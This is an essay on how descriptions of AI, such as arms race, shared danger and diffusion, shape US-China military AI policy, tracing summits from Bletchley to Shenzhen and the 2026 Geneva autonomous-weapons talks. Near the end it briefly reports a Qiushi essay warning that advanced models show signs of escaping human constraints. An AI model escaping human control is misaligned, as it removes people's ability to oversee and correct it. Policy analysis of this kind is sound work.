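Peter Quaranto, a former fellow at the University of Notre Dame, asks in a 2026 essay for the university's Kroc Institute whether people are designing AI for a future of war or to create the conditions for peace. He accepts that the United States, China and others are racing to develop military AI, and he supports a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, a goal that more than 120 countries have endorsed. He says countries that won't sign could still adopt voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs, to protect rational decision-making in a crisis, tighten information security and keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. He also wants far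 more money for AI that helps prevent or end wars.

Of all the alternatives, this one does the most to reduce the pressure on researchers to build weapons, because it gives those who know about conflict something else to work on. Its voluntary safeguards don't depend on trust, since even a hostile government wants to avoid an accidental war. But arms makers have long said that they work for peace too. Alex Karp, for example, argues that AI weapons will deter attacks. And a program that predicts where fighting will break out is as useful to someone planning an offensive as it is to a mediator.

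### Pressure at home and in the laboratory

All these descriptions are meant to change how people see the rivalry between countries. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London, suggests in the anthology that this may not be enough, because states can become locked into competitions driven as much by domestic pressures as by real geopolitical need. For example, a legislator who fears looking weak before an election, or an air force that wants a programme because the navy has one, would not change course on hearing that China's aims were mostly economic.

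Coyle adds a commercial version of this point. The leading AI companies are competing for market share, and one company's gain is nearly another's loss. She thinks people are tempted to assume that countries compete in the same way, when they don't. If she and Freedman are right, competition law and stricter rules on who advises the Pentagon could do more to slow military spending than finding a better metaphor.

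The anthology's contributors don't all take the same position. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, uses his country's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. A government could easily quote him to support a larger AI budget, including a military one.

Messages about AI can also be directed at the people who build it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2017 paper by its director, Seth Baum, on how to get developers to choose safe and beneficial designs. He distinguishes measures that outsiders impose, such as laws and funding conditions, from those that make developers want to choose such designs. Rules can succeed with almost no enforcement if people agree with them, as laws on cleaning up after dogs do. They can also backfire.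 Some people expect that a ban on burning the American flag would increase flag burning by making it a protest against censorship.

Baum therefore recommends building social norms among developers, choosing messengers they respect, framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to them, and stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial. This advice fits the researchers in the critics' argument better than grand strategy does, since an engineer deciding whether to join a project may care more about colleagues' opinions than the White House's. The advice also suggests that calling military researchers murderers would be a mistake, because they would probably defend their work more stubbornly.

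Defenders of military AI also use the techniques Baum describes. Karp, for example, invoked Oppenheimer, whom physicists admire, and tried to shame engineers who avoided military work. The techniques work for whichever side has the more respected messengers, and some of the most admired people in AI now run companies with Pentagon contracts.

The table applies the three tests to the six main descriptions. The last column uses invented wording to show how someone who wanted to race or arm might use each description.

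| Description | True to the rivalry? | Weakens the military pull? | Turned around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared project | Partly, and more outside the two powers | In civilian research | "We must lead so that we can share" |
| Shared danger | Yes, if advanced AI is hard to control | For superintelligence, hardly for drones | "The most careful country must go first" |
| Diffusion | Yes | No | "Our army must adopt it faster" |
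| Innovation race | Mostly, but it hides some weapons | Slightly | "Rules will make us lose" |
| Normal technology | Better for the economy than for war | Only for crash programmes | "Buy it like any other equipment" |
| Public benefit | It hardly describes the rivalry | Only if money follows | "Defence benefits the public" |

Of the six descriptions, diffusion is the most accurate and discourages military work the least, so a critic can't assume that correcting the description will also change the policy.

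### One budget argument in three versions

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Someone who saw AI as a shared danger might instead have proposed a national programme to ensure that nobody, including the United States, builds an AGI that they cannot control, and to develop ways for America and China to check each other's work. Someone who prioritised spreading the use of AI might have proposed a ten-year programme to help hospitals, schools and small firms make good use of AI that already exists.

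| | Race to AGI | Shared danger | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets most of the money** | Companies that build the largest models | Safety researchers and makers of monitoring tools | Colleges, small firms and public services |
| **What counts as success** | America has AGI before China | Both sides can show that their systems are under control | More workplaces use AI well |
| **If China slows down** | The programme loses much of its purpose | An agreement becomes easier | Nothing changes |
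| **Likely role of the Pentagon** | Major customer and sponsor | Help with verification | One user among many |

The new versions change the programme as well as the words, so the comparison is a little unfair. To isolate the effect of the words, suppose that Congress had already settled on a government computing centre costing $10 billion, an invented figure. All three arguments could justify the centre, but the choice between them would matter later, when officials decided who could use the machines. If the centre's legal purpose were to beat China, the Pentagon would have a strong claim to go first. If it were to prevent a loss of control, people testing dangerous models would have that claim. A university group working on crop disease would do best if the purpose were diffusion. The description could therefore affect what researchers work on even if it did not change the size of the budget.

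An amendment could undermine either rewritten version. A senator could add "and the armed forces" to the list of hospitals, schools and small firms. Another could argue that checking China's work had proved impossible and that America therefore had to build a controllable AGI first, which would restore the commission's original programme.

### Repeating the phrase and choosing words for effect

Anyone who warns against an AI arms race has to use the phrase, and so helps to spread it, as the signatories of the 2015 open letter did. The Cambridge anthology has "AI Arms Race" in its title, as do Coyle's and Turobov's essays. Many people will see only the titles and learn from them that there is an AI arms race to discuss.

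Silence would be worse, because the White House and the Pentagon now use such language themselves and would be the only ones left describing the matter. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment also showed that the phrase "arms race" doesn't always help the case for weapons. Critics can limit the damage by starting with particulars that readers can judge, such as the size of the Pentagon's drone request, and keeping "arms race" for cases where two countries are building up weapons against each other.

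A more serious objection is that choosing words for their effect is manipulation, whichever side does it. Schmid and colleagues complain that nationalist talk of a race is meant to create reality as well as describe it, and anyone who proposes a different framing hopes to do the same.

Any description of AI development leaves something out. Even a neutral phrase such as "AI competition" omits the cooperation. A choice of words becomes manipulative when it would stop working if the listener knew the reason for it. Someone who says "diffusion" because they think a country gains more from using AI than from inventing it can explain this openly without weakening their argument. A lobbyist who mentions China because it helps bills get through Congress would rather not explain that reason. By this standard, Baum's advice to frame beneficial AI attractively is harmless as long as the attractions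 are real. His advice on messengers needs more care, because a developer who accepts a rule only because a famous colleague recommended it has not judged the rule itself.

The same standard applies to critics of the arms-race frame. A campaigner who privately expects superintelligence within two years should not call AI a normal technology to calm people, and one who thinks China is cheating on an agreement should not call China a partner.

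## Have the other descriptions changed policy?

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly described AI as a shared problem and then signed joint documents. This is weak evidence that the description led them to sign, because officials who have already decided to cooperate will look for friendly words to explain their decision. A description deserves some credit if a government that heard it gave up something it wanted or accepted something it had previously refused.

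### From Bletchley to a promise on nuclear weapons

In November 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China and kept the invitation open after his predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw it. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China had now both accepted the shared-danger description in an official text.

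The signatories promised little, setting no limits on what anyone could build and leaving out military AI. On the summit's second day, Britain, the United States and several allies agreed with leading companies that governments would test new models, but China was not part of the agreement. The Biden administration had tightened controls on chip sales to China two weeks before the summit, and it did not relax them afterwards.

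The summit's most useful product was a regular scientific report on AI risks by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, draws on the latest edition to argue that the two countries should work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The description of AI as a shared danger helped by giving experts on both sides a common text, but it did not change what either government bought or sold.

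American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to change its policy, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained this promise. China's position changed more, since two months earlier it had declined to endorse a statement with similar wording at a summit on military AI in Seoul.

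Talks about common risks may have helped persuade China. But neither leader gave up a weapon or a plan, and leaders already want to control the decision to start a nuclear war. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. They might, for instance, let AI help detect a missile launch but not recommend a response. Sun also wants them to see each other as "co-risk bearers" rather than technological competitors, and he hopes other nuclear powers will adopt the 2024 promise.

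### Paris, and an answer in the language of the race

The French hosts centred the February 2025 Paris summit on public benefit. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the declaration had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

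The public-benefit description attracted some money. A new foundation, Current AI, started with $400 million for AI in the public interest, but President Macron's €110 billion of investment pledges for France were more than 250 times as large. The description did not change the position of either of the two governments that mattered most, because China already favoured such language and the Trump administration had come to reject it.

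### Two setbacks in the spring of 2026

When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who heads the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded lobby group, went further and said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. He said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it", according to Transformer.

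Kelly's charge was about whom the argument helped, and it left open whether Sanders was right about the danger. Working with China on AI requires meeting Chinese people, so anyone who proposes it can be attacked in this way. The attack did not silence Sanders, who in September introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI. The bill has not become law, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). But a well-known senator can withstand such attacks more easily than a young scientist who needs a visa or a Pentagon grant.

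The other setback came in May, when the White House postponed an order on AI safety, reportedly because of the race with China. By June, President Trump had issued the executive order on AI that Dario Amodei welcomed as a small step. If this was the postponed order, the race argument delayed it by only a few weeks. The argument may also have weakened it, since Amodei was still asking for much stronger rules.

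Either way, the order did not mark a general retreat from the race. Curi and Caputo (2026) write in *Scoop*, an Axios report from September, that the administration had "flatly rejected" industry calls to slow AI development, citing fierce competition with China. So the arms-race framing had its clearest effect against measures that would have held companies back. It is harder to tell how much of that effect came from the framing itself, because an administration that dislikes regulation would probably have resisted a slowdown even without a rival to point to.

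### A dialogue with two names

In the same month as the postponement, Trump met Xi in Beijing and agreed to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of Sanders's critics, took charge of them. In September he told Axios that the United States remained the leader in AI and was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks".

American interests explain much of this change. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials thought that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government trying to win a race wants that insight too. Xiao Qian, another of the Tsinghua researchers, says that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may find it hard to tell whether a failure in the other side's system is an accident or an attack, a danger that would worry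 even enemies.

Beijing did not accept every policy based on the idea that AI is a shared danger. When American companies called that month for slower AI development, the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected the idea by describing AI as a shared project. It warned against "fear-mongering" and asked for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". Thorbecke (2026) explains in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back.

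Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The two governments announced these in nearly the same words but gave the dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed "super intelligence" instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term.

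It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people aptly compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Such a channel can make an arms race less dangerous without slowing it. The two powers set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

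The meeting brought no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw the new working groups as a useful way to stop disputes from growing. The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Trump's description of AI had not changed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

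### The pledge in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced what looked like the first agreement between the two countries on military AI beyond nuclear weapons. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he describes the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning.

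The broadest version of the pledge was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would rule out a drone that picks its own target. Bessent then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which might allow the drone if the strike were small. Finally, he said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. A general who orders an offensive satisfies that version, even if machines then choose every target.

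The narrowest version would have changed nothing in the war with Iran, where AI ranked targets but, according to the military, humans made the final decisions. It would also allow the battle-management agents that Pete Hegseth ordered in January, so it would give engineers working on either kind of system no reason to stop.

The Chinese account was vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control", but the article doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi may still have made such a promise, since governments often leave things out of these summaries. A week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

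Bessent said that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and American policy was consistent with this. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

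A leader who wants to be known as a peacemaker benefits from such a pledge whatever he thinks of AI. Sun had pointed out before the summit that Trump wanted that image, and thought it gave China an opening to extend the nuclear promise. That wish explains the Shenzhen agreement at least as well as a change in how Trump saw the technology. The description may still matter later, because an official who wants to stop a fully autonomous system can now quote the president's promise.

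### A warning in the party's own journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

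The essay is evidence against the view that Chinese officials talk about AI risk only to slow down the Americans. The journal's main readers are party officials, and alarming them would be an unlikely way to deceive Washington. But the essay doesn't show that foreign campaigners persuaded Beijing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). The policy was therefore already under way when the essay appeared, though the essay may make it easier to defend inside the party.

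It also fits what the Foreign Ministry said in September. A government can believe that AI might escape control and still refuse a slowdown that would leave its rival ahead.

The White House has issued no comparable warning. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, but he did not define the term (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Since Trump now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, he may have meant anything from chatbots to machines far beyond human ability. This official usage obscures the particular danger that researchers had used the word to warn about. After the trip, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were using in cyberattacks.

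Sanders, an American socialist, gave warnings much closer to those in the essay from *Qiushi*, a Chinese party journal. Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) that in the Senate early in December he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban. The similarity will not help him answer the critics who called him a dupe of Beijing.

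### Thirteen years to start drafting

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments did not decide whether it will be binding.

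Campaigners in these talks have mostly described the issue as human control over killing. That description presents a kind of shared danger, but it doesn't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence or China. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Because the conference works by consensus, either could have blocked the decision.

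The United States thus accepted a faster timetable than it had asked for, which is more than the description achieved in Paris or Shenzhen. The concession was small, since the United States can still refuse a binding final text. Autonomous weapons were mostly a prediction in 2013, but by 2026 the war in Ukraine had brought them close to reality, and many governments had reason to fear facing them. The campaigners' language probably helped by keeping the subject on the agenda until then.

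Of these agreements, the one in Geneva could matter most to researchers. Hegseth wants every AI supplier to allow "any lawful use" of its models, so a treaty that bound the United States would reduce what the Pentagon could demand. Such a treaty might partly write into law the limit on lethal autonomous warfare, one of two limits that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business defending. Engineers could cite a nonbinding text, but it wouldn't protect them.

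The Pentagon is moving ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command before the experts in Geneva finish their draft. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, nine days after the Geneva agreement, that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The experts' draft is due about a year after that target date.
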